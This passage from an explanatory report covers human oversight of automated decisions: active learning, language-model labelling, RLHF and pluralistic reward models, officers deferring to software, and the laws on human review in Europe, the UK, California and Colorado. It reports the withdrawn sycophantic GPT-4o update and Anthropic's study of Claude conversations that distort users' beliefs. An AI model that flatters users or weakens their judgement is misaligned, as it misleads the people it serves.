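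The most worrying failure involves rare harms that the model is never uncertain about. Cormack and Grossman imagine a collection of a million emails and 100,000 spreadsheets, where 1% of each are relevant. A random training set of 1,100 documents would include about 100 spreadsheets, with more than a one-in-three chance that none of them are relevant. The model could then learn to classify every spreadsheet as irrelevant. Choosing examples by uncertainty would make this worse, because a model that is confident in that classification will never pick a spreadsheet for a person to check.

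In the same way, a lender's model might confidently classify everyone on parental leave as having no dependable income, and no analyst would ever get the chance to correct it. Adding a few random applications to each batch would help reveal common blind spots but could easily miss rare ones, so somebody has to think of those and look for them.

### When random selection does as well

Recent studies often find that selection rules offer little benefit over choosing examples at random. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) trained models to detect hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments. None of the four selection rules they tried reliably beat random choice. A language model had already filtered 277,902 comments down to the 25,974 about immigration, which left less room for a selection rule to improve the results.

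*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for choosing which pairs of answers to compare when training language models. Selecting pairs by uncertainty gave no consistent advantage over selecting them at random, and each round took about 20 times as long. It did keep one small model from losing much of its general ability in some runs. Oh and colleagues suggest that modern language models already know so much that a random sample teaches them what they still need.

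Choosing examples does sometimes work better than drawing them at random. In *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025), a model trained on 256,000 selected examples clearly beat one trained on the same number drawn at random from a pool of over a million. But the benefit may fade during a project. *Empirical Evaluations of Active Learning Strategies in Legal Document Review* (2019) found that a popular strategy quickly identified informative documents but became less effective over time.

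Selection seems most useful when the thing people are looking for is rare, the pool is large and unsorted, and they have a few good examples to start with. Otherwise, random sampling is a sensible default because it is simple and its labels suit any model. A lender that isn't sure which to use can choose half of its first few batches at random and the other half by selection, train a model on each half, and compare the two on the test.

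### Labels from language models

Language models can now label so cheaply that choosing a few good examples may matter less than it did. Hakimi and colleagues paid about $316 for 3,800 human labels, while GPT-5.2 labelled the whole pool for $28. They trained classifiers on each set and scored them from 0 to 1, counting both kinds of comment equally. One of the four types of classifier scored 0.77 with the GPT-5.2 labels and 0.73 with the human ones. The 530 human labels picked by the entropy rule cost $44 and gave a score of 0.70. The GPT-5.2 labels also gave higher scores with two other types of classifier, but a lower score with the fourth.

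The wording of the question affected the labels. Hakimi and colleagues got good labels by first asking whether a comment referred to immigrants or immigration and then whether it portrayed them negatively. When they combined these into a single question, GPT-5.2 tended to flag any comment that mentioned immigration and had a negative tone. People had also agreed poorly on a single question in an early trial.

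People still supplied the 1,200 labels used in the test. An expert relabelled 120 of them and agreed with the majority of the human labellers on 88.3% (kappa 0.73). Without labels like these, nobody would know whether GPT-5.2 had done well. If a lender took both its training labels and its test labels from one language model, the test would mostly measure how well the lender's own model copied the language model.

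Classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels were also more confident when they were wrong. They made between 11% and 30% of their errors with over 90% confidence, compared with 2% to 14% for classifiers trained on human labels. If a lender used the cheaper labels, an officer could see fewer of the remaining errors, because fewer would fall below the lender's confidence threshold for review.

Some researchers want to remove human labellers altogether. *Next Generation Active Learning* (2026) uses several language models as labellers and treats their disagreement with the model being trained as a sign that a label may be wrong. *From Selection to Generation* (2025) surveys such methods and also covers ones that divide the labelling between people and language models. The lender could have a language model label ordinary bank statements while its analysts label the test cases and the disputed ones.

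### Who chooses the questions

Active learning makes good use of experts' time by giving them hard cases to label. These cases also show where instructions are vague. In the survey by Romberg and colleagues, 24% of active learning users had adopted it partly to find difficult examples for their labelling guidelines.

But active learning gives people no say over which questions they answer. *A literature survey of active machine learning* (Olsson, 2009) defines it as a technique in which the learning algorithm controls the data used for learning. An analyst can label the couple's income dependable or not, but can't reply that the lender should be asking whether the couple can manage until the pension starts, or point out that no applicant on parental leave has come up in months.

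The lender can give analysts some of that control. It could add a "wrong question" button with a comment box, as long as someone who can change the labels reads the comments. It could also reserve ten places in each batch for applications that analysts nominate. An officer who remembers the couple could then nominate other severance cases, including those where the model was confident.

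## Turning corrections and preferences into training

People can influence the next version of a model by labelling data, but they also give feedback as they work. For example, an officer might overrule a decision, a customer might click a thumbs-down, or a clerk might send the software's draft unchanged. Developers can train on all of these, but they contain different information.

Suppose the lender also uses a language model to write letters to the applicants it refuses.

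| Feedback | Example | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected answer | A clerk rewrites the letter | What the clerk thinks it should say | Which changes mattered, and why |
| Rating | A customer gives it two stars | Roughly how satisfied the customer was | What was wrong with it |
| Choice between two | A clerk prefers letter A to letter B | Which is better | How much better, and whether either is good enough |
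| Written reason | "It gives the wrong appeal deadline" | What to fix | Little, but few people bother to write one |
| Silent signal | A clerk sends the draft unchanged | What people do in thousands of cases | Whether anyone read the letter |

A simple rating is quick to give but hard for developers to act on. *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography* describes a system in which radiologists could only click to agree or disagree with the AI. A developer can't tell from those clicks whether the AI missed a tumour or mistook a shadow for one. In *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, radiologists asked for a way to mark where an error was and add a brief comment, particularly for recurring mistakes such as false alarms caused by heart monitor leads.

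Written comments can help models correct their answers much more often. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had two models revise 1,000 answers that users had criticised in real conversations. The larger model fixed the problem 89% of the time when it saw the criticism and 70% when it didn't. For the smaller model, the figures were 53% and 26%.

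Part of this gap comes from the scoring, which counted a revision as a fix only if it dealt with the criticism. The automated check for fixes also agreed poorly with a human checker on these conversations (kappa 0.24). It agreed much better (kappa 0.81) on errors the researchers had planted. Feedback helped with those errors too, raising the smaller model's fix rate from 43% to 78%.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues also asked another AI model to judge which revision was better. In the real conversations where only the revision made with feedback fixed the problem, the judge preferred that revision 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. A lender that relied on such a judge could wrongly conclude that its customers' comments were useless.

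Even a good comment may apply only to the person who wrote it. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the next person who asks may want cheese. An AI model classified only 47.9% of the criticism in these conversations as applying to everyone who might ask the same question.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Chatbot developers have relied heavily on choices between two answers. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that people are much better at recognising a good answer than at defining one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns those choices into training. For the lender's letters, it would work like this:

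1. The language model writes two letters about the same refusal, and a clerk picks the better one. Clerks do this for thousands of pairs.
2. Developers use the choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any letter a single score.
3. The language model writes more letters, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring letters more likely. A penalty keeps the language model from drifting too far from its original behaviour.

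Step 2 usually relies on the Bradley-Terry model, which converts a difference between two rewards into the chance that a person prefers one answer to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If letter A has a reward of 2 and letter B a reward of 1, the formula gives a probability of 1/(1 + e^−1), or 73%, that people prefer A. Rewards of 12 and 11 would give the same result, because only the difference matters. A high reward therefore means only that people would probably choose a letter over the alternatives, not that the letter is good. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, calls the formula a useful approximation that often works well.

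Developers fit the rewards by minimising a penalty for each choice, ln(1 + e^−(r_chosen − r_rejected)). If the two letters' rewards differ by 1, the penalty is 0.31 when the clerk chose the letter with the higher reward and 1.31 when the clerk chose the other. Minimising the penalty trains the reward model to give higher rewards to the kind of letter that clerks choose.

A model can't learn much about values that rarely come up in the comparisons it is trained on. BIICL cites a study that found well-being, justice, and human and animal rights to be among the least represented values in RLHF data.

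### How disagreement disappears

Suppose 60% of clerks prefer a short letter and 40% prefer a long one that explains more. The reward gap that best fits these choices is ln(0.60/0.40), or about 0.41. The reward model still reflects the disagreement, since a gap of 0.41 predicts a 60:40 split. But the language model is trained to get high scores, and the short letter always scores higher.

How much of the minority's preference survives depends on how hard developers push for reward. Halpern and colleagues give the ideal result of step 3, in which the new probability of each answer is proportional to its old probability times e^(βr). Here r is the reward, and β is larger when the penalty for drifting is weaker. If the model originally wrote short and long letters equally often, the outcome is:

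| β | Short letters | Long letters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 5 | 88% | 12% |
| 10 | 98% | 2% |

Some developers discard information about disagreement even earlier by recording only the majority's choice for each pair, so a 60:40 split looks the same as a unanimous vote.

A 60:40 split can also mean different things, even though the reward gap is always 0.41. Perhaps all the clerks thought the letters were about equally good and more or less guessed. Or perhaps 60% slightly preferred the short letter, while 40% knew that many applicants would not understand it.

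With more than two answers, the majority's favourite can lose. Given enough data and a flexible reward model, Bradley-Terry training ranks answers by their Borda score, the average chance that people prefer an answer to a randomly drawn alternative. Suppose the lender adds a third letter, a copy of the long one with a clumsy sentence added. Everyone prefers the original to the copy, but the clerks who like long letters still prefer the copy to the short letter, so the long letter can score higher than the short one even if most clerks prefer the short one.

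| | Against short | Against long | Against clumsy copy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Long | 40% | | 100% | 70% |
| Clumsy copy | 40% | 0% | | 20% |

The long letter now gets the highest reward, although no clerk has changed their mind. Language models tend to produce many near-copies of the same answer, so in practice, which answer gets the highest reward can depend on which copies happened to be in the comparison.

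### Methods that keep several views

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends keeping a record of who disagrees with whom, on which items and with what confidence, before anyone decides how the system should act. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites PRISM, a study of 1,500 people from 75 countries, which found that preferences about AI answers are subjective and depend on context. Some disagreement therefore reflects real differences in preference rather than error, and developers should not average it away.

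With such a record, developers can fit a reward model for each person. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) does this by learning a few basic reward functions that everyone shares and a set of weights for each person. Suppose one function rewards brevity and another rewards explanation. The short letter scores 3 and 1 on these, and the long letter scores 1 and 3. For a clerk with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the short letter scores 2.6 overall and the long one 1.4. For a clerk with weights of 0.3 and 0.7, they score 1.6 and 2.4. The method then treats these personal reward models as potential members of a jury. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes a similar framework, PAL, which borrows from how political scientists map voters' positions.

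Other methods replace the single reward with a range of possible rewards, so that an answer people disagree about gets a wider range than one they all find mediocre. Choices between pairs of answers aren't enough to measure that range. If rewards follow a bell curve, an average gap of 0.25 with a combined standard deviation of 1 predicts a 60:40 split, and so does a gap of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 2. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) adds coarse labels of each answer's quality to solve this problem. It also reports that an earlier model of this type performed about as well as Bradley-Terry, so keeping more information doesn't necessarily improve results.

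A third approach, Nash learning from human feedback, skips the reward score and trains the model directly on how often people prefer one answer to another. Halpern and colleagues report that it has the best theoretical guarantees for people's overall welfare when the only data available are these comparisons.

*Hidden Consensus* cites an experiment by Ali and colleagues in which the model's behaviour depended on who gave the feedback, what rating scale they used and how the developers treated disagreement. Even developers who preserve every view may train the model to give one answer, and then someone has to decide whose view prevails. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, the best single policy under certain conditions is the one with the highest average reward across types of user. Finding that policy may require knowing each person's type, which developers often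 don't know.

The lender may not need any of these methods for its letters, because it could ask applicants whether they want the short or long version.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

Users' approval can be a poor guide even when users agree with each other. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become too eager to please, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

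OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and other features. Each change looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably made the sycophancy worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. This early assessment doesn't show how much of the problem came from the ratings alone.

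The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests and in a small trial with users. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because users seemed to like it, and later called this the wrong decision.

The user trial was unlikely to catch the problem because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. Its signals included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A lender that trains a model to write letters using customer satisfaction should also judge the letters by something else, such as whether customers understand why the lender refused them and how to appeal.

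OpenAI said it would start testing models for sycophancy before release and would let concerns about their behaviour block a launch even when user trials look good. It had pointed out in an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that a single default personality can't suit 500 million weekly users.

Developers can also try to fix the reward. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) discusses a penalty that stops a reward model from favouring answers just because they agree with the user. The penalty doesn't teach a model when to change its answer, so the paper also proposes tests in which a user disputes what the model said. A good model would revise its answer if the user offered new evidence or an argument, but not if the user merely insisted.

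### Conversations that weaken users' own judgement

In January 2026 Anthropic published an analysis of 1.5 million conversations with its chatbot, Claude. Anthropic looked for conversations that could distort users' beliefs, replace their value judgements or lead them to act against their own values. For example, Claude might confirm a conspiracy theory, call a user's partner toxic, or write a message that the user sends unchanged to a relative.

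Severe cases were rare. About 1 conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort beliefs, 1 in 2,100 to distort value judgements and 1 in 6,000 to distort actions. The researchers usually couldn't see whether these conversations did harm.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind the analysis, used a separate sample of over 500,000 interactions that users had given a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

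Users gave below-average ratings when there were signs that they had actually made value judgements or taken actions that weren't their own. This isn't very surprising, because the researchers often identified these cases by users' expressions of regret. More worryingly, users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings, since people who don't know they have been misled have no reason to click thumbs-down.

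The ratings don't prove that users prefer to have their judgement weakened. People who leave ratings may differ from those who don't. They also rated whole conversations, so they may have liked something else in the conversation. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model trained on people's preferences would favour such replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite them, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and used the reward model to pick the best answers. The reward model, which developers had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, didn't change the share of harmful replies much, whereas raw thumbs-up ratings might have raised it.

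These results suggest that developers should ask for feedback again after users have had time to see the consequences. A lender could ask borrowers about its advice six months into the loan as well as at the end of the chat.

### When a model learns from itself

A lender's officers may not provide safer training data than its customers' ratings do. If officers tend to defer to the software, many of their decisions just repeat the software's recommendations.

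Suppose the lender stores the final decision on each of its 1,000 least certain applications as the right answer for training the next model. The software gets 400 of these wrong, and officers change 5% of the 600 right decisions to wrong ones. The table shows the results if officers catch 60% of the software's errors and if they catch only 30%.

| | Catch rate 60% | Catch rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
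| Software errors stored as right answers | 160 | 280 |
| Officers' own errors stored as right answers | 30 | 30 |
| Wrong labels in total | 190 | 310 |
| Software's real accuracy | 60% | 60% |
| Software's accuracy measured against the labels | 73% | 85% |

When officers pay less attention, the software appears to improve even though the training data get worse. Repayment records can reveal some of the wrong labels, but only for loans that the lender made.

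*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) found the same effect in an experiment with 410 people. Participants read excerpts from community conversations, many about Covid vaccines, and chose which themes applied to each. Some saw suggestions from a language model, and others worked without them. Five people labelled each excerpt, and the majority decided its themes.

People who labeled the vaccine conversations alone chose 40% of the labels GPT-4 gave. People who saw GPT-4's suggestions chose 81% to 87% of its labels, depending on how the researchers presented the suggestions. This made GPT-4 appear more accurate. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its labels that were right with the share of the right labels it found, was 0.47 against the labels of people who worked alone and 0.79 against the labels of people who saw its suggestions.

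The suggestions could also have changed a study's conclusions. People working alone found 4 excerpts in which someone based a vaccine decision on data, while people with suggestions found 19.

This doesn't prove that the assisted labels were worse, because the task was subjective, the participants weren't experts, and GPT-4 may have pointed out themes they had missed. But nobody can use those labels to check whether GPT-4 was right. The suggestions made people more confident but didn't save time.

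Bonuses may not make people more independent. In *Bias in the Loop*, the experiment on greenhouse gas figures described earlier, paying the best performers a bonus made no meaningful difference to how well people corrected the suggestions.

#### What happens after repeated updates

Errors can build up if developers keep retraining a model on labels that it has influenced. In *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022) simulated this with hospital records from two decades, using a model that predicted which intensive-care patients would die within 48 hours. The researchers feared that doctors would believe a false alarm and stop treatment, the patient would die, and the false alarm would then be recorded as a correct prediction.

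The researchers updated the model every year and assumed that every false alarm was recorded as a death. The model got worse at its real task, although its performance could look stable or even better when measured against the corrupted records. When false alarms were common, complex models declined more because they were better at fitting the wrong labels.

Adam and colleagues found that human corrections helped considerably. A model that had half of its false alarms corrected at random held up much better than one whose cut-off produced half as many false alarms in the first place. Real reviewers, however, are more likely to miss plausible errors, which could then accumulate.

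### Keeping the labels independent

The most direct safeguard is to have officers decide some applications without seeing the software's output. These blind labels may be less accurate. If officers working alone get 75% of the 1,000 difficult applications right, they will produce 250 wrong labels, compared with 190 when they review the software's decisions and catch 60% of its errors. But 160 of those 190 are the software's mistakes, which training would reinforce. The officers' independent mistakes do less damage because they are more likely to be scattered.

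The lender can therefore use both kinds of label for training, as long as it records which is which. For each label, it should store who made it, whether they had seen the software's output, and which version of the software produced that output. It should give little or no weight to an acceptance that took five seconds.

Recording why reviewers overrode a model helps developers decide which overrides to train on. An approval based on a severance agreement, for instance, is of little use for training until the model has access to that document. If a welfare caseworker excused a late claim out of mercy, developers shouldn't train a model to treat the claim as on time.

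Experts can settle doubtful labels. Suppose officers label 200 of the difficult applications blind, and they are right 75% of the time while the software is right 60% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, the officers and the software will disagree on 90 applications. A senior analyst can decide those, ideally without knowing which answer came from the software. The officers and the software will agree on the other 110, but both will be wrong on 20 of them, so the analyst should check a sample of the agreements too.

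Finally, the lender needs a test set that never enters training. *Who's afraid of synthetic data?*, an article on simulated patients in medicine, recommends keeping a permanent set of real examples for testing. It also recommends adding model-made data to the real data, up to a fixed limit, instead of replacing the real data. In research it cites, models reliably got worse when developers kept replacing their training data, but could stay stable when developers added to the data and kept the real examples.

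The lender's test set should have blind labels that an expert has checked. Developers should use it sparingly, because if they consult it after every small change, they will gradually pick versions that happen to suit those applications. The lender should also add new cases each year as its borrowers change. If the software agrees with its reviewers more and more but its score on the test set doesn't rise, the reviewers are probably deferring to the software more.

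## Legal risk that case-by-case review misses

A lender that has officers review its software's decisions may hope the law will treat those decisions as human, so that special rules on automated decisions don't apply. That hope is often reasonable if the review is real. The lender may also hope to answer a lawsuit by pointing out that a person decided, but that usually isn't a reasonable hope.

Rules on automated decisions mostly cover how an organisation reaches a decision, such as whether a refused applicant can ask for human review. Discrimination, contract and consumer protection laws cover what the organisation did and whom it harmed, and they applied to human decisions long before anyone used software. If a bank unlawfully turns down more women than men, proof that an officer read every file doesn't make those refusals lawful.

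The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) addresses both questions. It gives people rights when software has a real influence on an important decision about them, such as a loan or a job. Complying with the act is no defence to a breach of any other law, and neither is using automated technology. So a company could meet every requirement for human review and still lose a discrimination case. Conversely, software that refuses a loan on its own for a lawful reason may break a rule about notices without discriminating against anyone.

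### What counts as human involvement

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. There are exceptions, such as when the decision is necessary for a contract, but the organisation must then let the person ask for human intervention and contest the result.

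Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about Schufa, the German credit agency, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to lend. Having a loan officer click "confirm" at the end therefore doesn't necessarily keep the process outside Article 22.

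The other ruling concerned drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for suspected fraud. Uber said a specialist team had reviewed the software's findings, and in 2021 a district court in Amsterdam accepted that people had made the decisions. The appeal court disagreed in April 2023 because Uber had not shown that its employees' involvement was much more than symbolic. An organisation that relies on human review in Europe should therefore be able to prove what its reviewers contributed.

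Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to companies that build high-risk systems, which include most software for assessing people's creditworthiness. They must design each system so that a person can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop it. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as lending, so a lender should check which date applies to its system. Meeting Article 14 doesn't settle the question under Article 22, because someone who could have stopped the system may have had no part in the decision about a particular couple.

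The UK replaced its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the new Articles 22A to 22D, a decision is solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved, and organisations judging this must consider how far profiling produced the decision. Organisations may make most such decisions if they tell the people affected and let them comment, contest the result and get a person to intervene. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data such as health records. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

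California has a more specific test. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that its rules on automated decisions, which take effect on 1 January 2027, apply only if a business uses a system's output to make a significant decision without human involvement. For a person's involvement to count, they must:

- know how to interpret and use the output
- review and analyse the output and any other relevant information
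- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

The German bank's risk analysts would probably pass this test, but its front-desk advisers probably wouldn't when the traffic light is red, because they have no authority to approve the loan. A bank with both kinds of employee could therefore make human and automated decisions in the same branch.

### Colorado's presumption

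Colorado bases its rules on the software's influence on the decision. Its act on automated decision-making passed the Senate by 34 votes to 1 and the House by 57 to 6, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The act replaces a 2024 law that never took effect, and it covers decisions from 1 January 2027 in education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services.

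The act applies when a system's output "materially influences" one of these decisions. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for instance by ranking or scoring people. A tool used only to summarise or organise documents for human review doesn't count.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether a score affected a recruiter who also read the application. The legislature let the attorney general adopt rules on this, including presumptions. In August the attorney general's office proposed two alternative standards. Byte Back (2026), a law blog, pointed out that both would presume influence in certain cases and let companies rebut the presumption, but one would make rebuttal easier.

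*Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter for recruiters, quotes the rules that the attorney general adopted on 19 November. Under Rule 6.2, the law presumes that an output materially influenced a hiring decision if it ranked, scored, classified or recommended a person and the employer reviewed it before or during the decision. In practice, if the recruiter saw a candidate's score, the employer has to show that the score didn't materially influence the decision.

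#### Evidence that a person decided

An employer can rebut the presumption with evidence about the person who made the decision. According to Staney, the rules list evidence that this person:

- independently reviewed or analysed substantial information other than the output
- had the time reasonably necessary to do so
- had the authority to conduct their own review
- had expertise in the subject.

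Evidence that the employer made a decision inconsistent with the output also helps.

In one example in the rules, a hiring manager reviews work samples, interviews each candidate and looks at each candidate's AI score. The presumption applies because the manager saw the score, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the review. The employer can't rebut it if the manager relies on the AI's ranking alone and hires whoever came first.

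A lender would need similar records. If they show that an officer spent 12 minutes on an application, opened the bank statements, phoned the applicant and could have approved the loan without asking a supervisor, they are good evidence that the officer made an independent decision. Records showing that the officer spent only 40 seconds on the summary screen would count against the lender.

People often can't tell when software has swayed them, as the experiments on deference showed, so a recruiter's assurance that they ignored a score is weak evidence. The employer also has the records, or could have kept them, while a rejected candidate can't find out how the recruiter decided. These reasons support the presumption, even though it may seem harsh on a recruiter who glanced at a score and did ignore it.

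Evidence of disagreement is more troublesome, because only about half of the invented lender's overrides are right. A manager who encouraged more overrides to strengthen the lender's legal position could easily make its decisions worse. The lender would do better to document ordinary reviews well, including those where the officer agreed.

If the company rebuts the presumption, the act's notices and rights don't apply to that use of the software. Staney notes that the presumption decides only whether the act covers the software, not whether anyone discriminated.

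| Rules | What the person has to contribute | Effect if they do |
|---|---|---|
| EU, GDPR Article 22 | More than a symbolic step | The final decision isn't solely automated, though an earlier score may be |
| EU, AI Act Article 14 | Effective oversight | The oversight duty is met, and the system is still high-risk |
| UK, Articles 22A to 22D | Meaningful involvement | The safeguards for solely automated decisions don't apply |
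| California | Understanding, analysis and authority | The rules on automated decisions don't apply |
| Colorado | Independent review, with time, authority and expertise | The company can rebut the presumption of influence |

None of the effects in the last column is protection against a discrimination claim.

#### Review after a refusal

In Colorado, human review also has a role after the decision. If a covered system influenced a refusal, the company must tell the person within 30 days what part the system played and how to exercise their rights. The person can then ask the company to correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, to have a human reconsider the decision.

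The Colorado General Assembly's definition of "meaningful human review" requires a reviewer who is trained in how to review and has authority to approve, modify or override the decision. The reviewer must consider the relevant primary evidence available and must not default to the system's output. They also need enough information to understand the output's purpose and limitations, the kinds of data behind it and the main factors that produced it.

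Staney reports that the adopted rules give a company 10 days to confirm a request for review and 45 days to finish the review, and that AI may not assist in it. A company that bought software to reduce its staff may therefore need trained people to handle appeals, even if nobody reviews the original decisions.

If the couple with the severance payment lived in Colorado, they could use these rights to correct a record that showed no income, and then ask a person to reconsider the refusal in light of the severance agreement. They could not demand a correction to the risk score, because the act excludes opinions, predictions and scores from the right to correction.

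#### Status and enforcement

On 3 December 2026, Staney described the rules as adopted but not yet final. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Only the attorney general can enforce it, so a refused applicant can't sue under it. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a fixable violation before suing. Companies that violate the act knowingly or repeatedly have no right to this period.

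A court case may delay enforcement further. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued over the 2024 law, and the US Justice Department joined the case on its side. In April a federal magistrate judge approved a pause in enforcement that xAI and the attorney general had agreed to. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that the pause covers alleged violations up to the 14th day after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. xAI must make that request within 28 days of the final adoption of rules under the 2024 law or any law that replaces it, according to *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026) by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs.

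Staney treats enforcement of the new act as on hold for the same reason. Relying on this is risky for other companies, since the order came from one company's challenge to an earlier law. Even if the order protects them, they would have only two weeks after the ruling to start complying. The pause also doesn't stop lawsuits under other laws.

#### Objections from business and consumer groups

Business groups objected to the timetable and to the breadth of the act. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. The attorney general's office had said it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapted. Crenshaw replied that this statement doesn't bind later enforcement decisions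 and that the office had given no examples of such violations. He also wanted a narrower presumption, closer to the wording of the act.

The technology trade group CCIA (2026) had argued in July that the act should not cover general-purpose AI tools when a person keeps full authority over the decision, even if that person refers to the output. The adopted presumption gives companies much less, because that authority is only one of the things they can use to rebut it.

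The complaint about time seems fair, since companies had only about six weeks between the adoption of the rules and the start of the act to hire and train reviewers. CCIA's proposal is harder to defend. Its exemption would cover the kind of review that adds least, where an officer has full authority to disagree with the software but never does.

By contrast, the privacy organisation EPIC joined the Consumer Federation of America and the children's group Fairplay in calling for stronger rules. In a separate comment, Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, the graduate student Kerry Thornhill argued that an invitation to appeal isn't enough, because people also need to know the grounds for a decision to find out what may be wrong with it. Thornhill wanted companies to record what their reviewers considered. Companies could also use these records to rebut the presumption.

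### A gap that no single file shows

All of these tests concern the decision about one person. But some legal problems appear only when somebody adds the decisions up.

Suppose an employer uses software to screen job applicants, and recruiters review every result. Of 1,000 applicants from each group, 600 from group A pass (60%) and 450 from group B pass (45%). An applicant from group B is therefore three-quarters as likely to pass as one from group A (0.45/0.60 = 0.75).

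A recruiter is unlikely to notice the difference in pass rates. In a day with ten files from each group, a recruiter would pass on average six people from group A and four or five from group B, and the numbers would vary from day to day. Each refusal may also look sound. If the employer rejects anyone who has been out of work for more than a year, the recruiter can check that the applicant's record shows such a gap, but has not been asked whether the rule predicts who will do the job well, or whether it mostly excludes people who took time off to care for children.

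Recruiters can also create the difference themselves:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Passed by the software | 500 | 500 |
| Refusals that recruiters changed to passes | 100 | 0 |
| Passes that recruiters changed to refusals | 0 | 50 |
| Final passes | 600 | 450 |

In this version the software passes both groups at the same rate, and 150 overrides produce the whole gap. Each override may have a plausible written reason, such as "strong references" or "unclear career path". In Colorado, the overrides would help the employer show that its recruiters exercised independent judgement, but would also help a rejected applicant's lawyer show where the gap came from.

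#### The four-fifths guideline

US federal agencies published a rule of thumb for such gaps in 1978. If the selection rate for a race, sex or ethnic group is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate, the agencies generally regard the gap as evidence of adverse impact. The employer's ratio of 0.75 is below 0.8. At least 480 applicants from group B would have to pass to reach the guideline, 30 more than did.

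The ratio alone is a crude measure because it ignores the number of applicants. If 12 of 20 people from group A pass and 9 of 20 from group B, the ratio is again 0.75, but the difference could easily be luck. With the same pass rates and 1,000 people in each group, luck is a very poor explanation, because the margin of error around the 15-point gap runs from about 11 to 19 percentage points.

A ratio above 0.8 can also hide a real difference. If 99% of one group and 90% of another pass, the ratio is 0.91, although people in the second group are ten times as likely to be refused. An employer should therefore compare refusal rates as well as pass rates.

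Being above or below the four-fifths threshold doesn't prove whether an employer complied with the law. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law on discrimination at work, applicants can challenge a practice that has a disparate impact, meaning that it puts one group at a disadvantage, even unintentionally. The employer then has to show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. It can still lose if it refused to adopt a workable alternative that would have done less harm.

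The guideline is now a weaker predictor of what federal agencies will do, because in April 2025 President Trump ordered them to give disparate-impact cases low priority. But an executive order can't repeal a statute, so applicants can still sue under Title VII. States can also enforce their own laws, and Colorado's new act confirms that both a system's developer and the organisation that uses it may be liable under state discrimination law.

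An employer's main defence is therefore a good reason for its screening rule. The recruiters' files can show that they applied the rule correctly, but can't justify the rule if nobody checked whether it predicts good work.

### Health insurance and hiring in court

Three US lawsuits show how claims about human review reach the courts. The rulings described here decided whether claims could go forward, without deciding whether the allegations were true.

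#### Cigna

ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the health insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software had compared each patient's diagnosis with the treatment and picked out mismatches. Patients then sued, alleging that doctors had signed the refusals in batches without opening the files.

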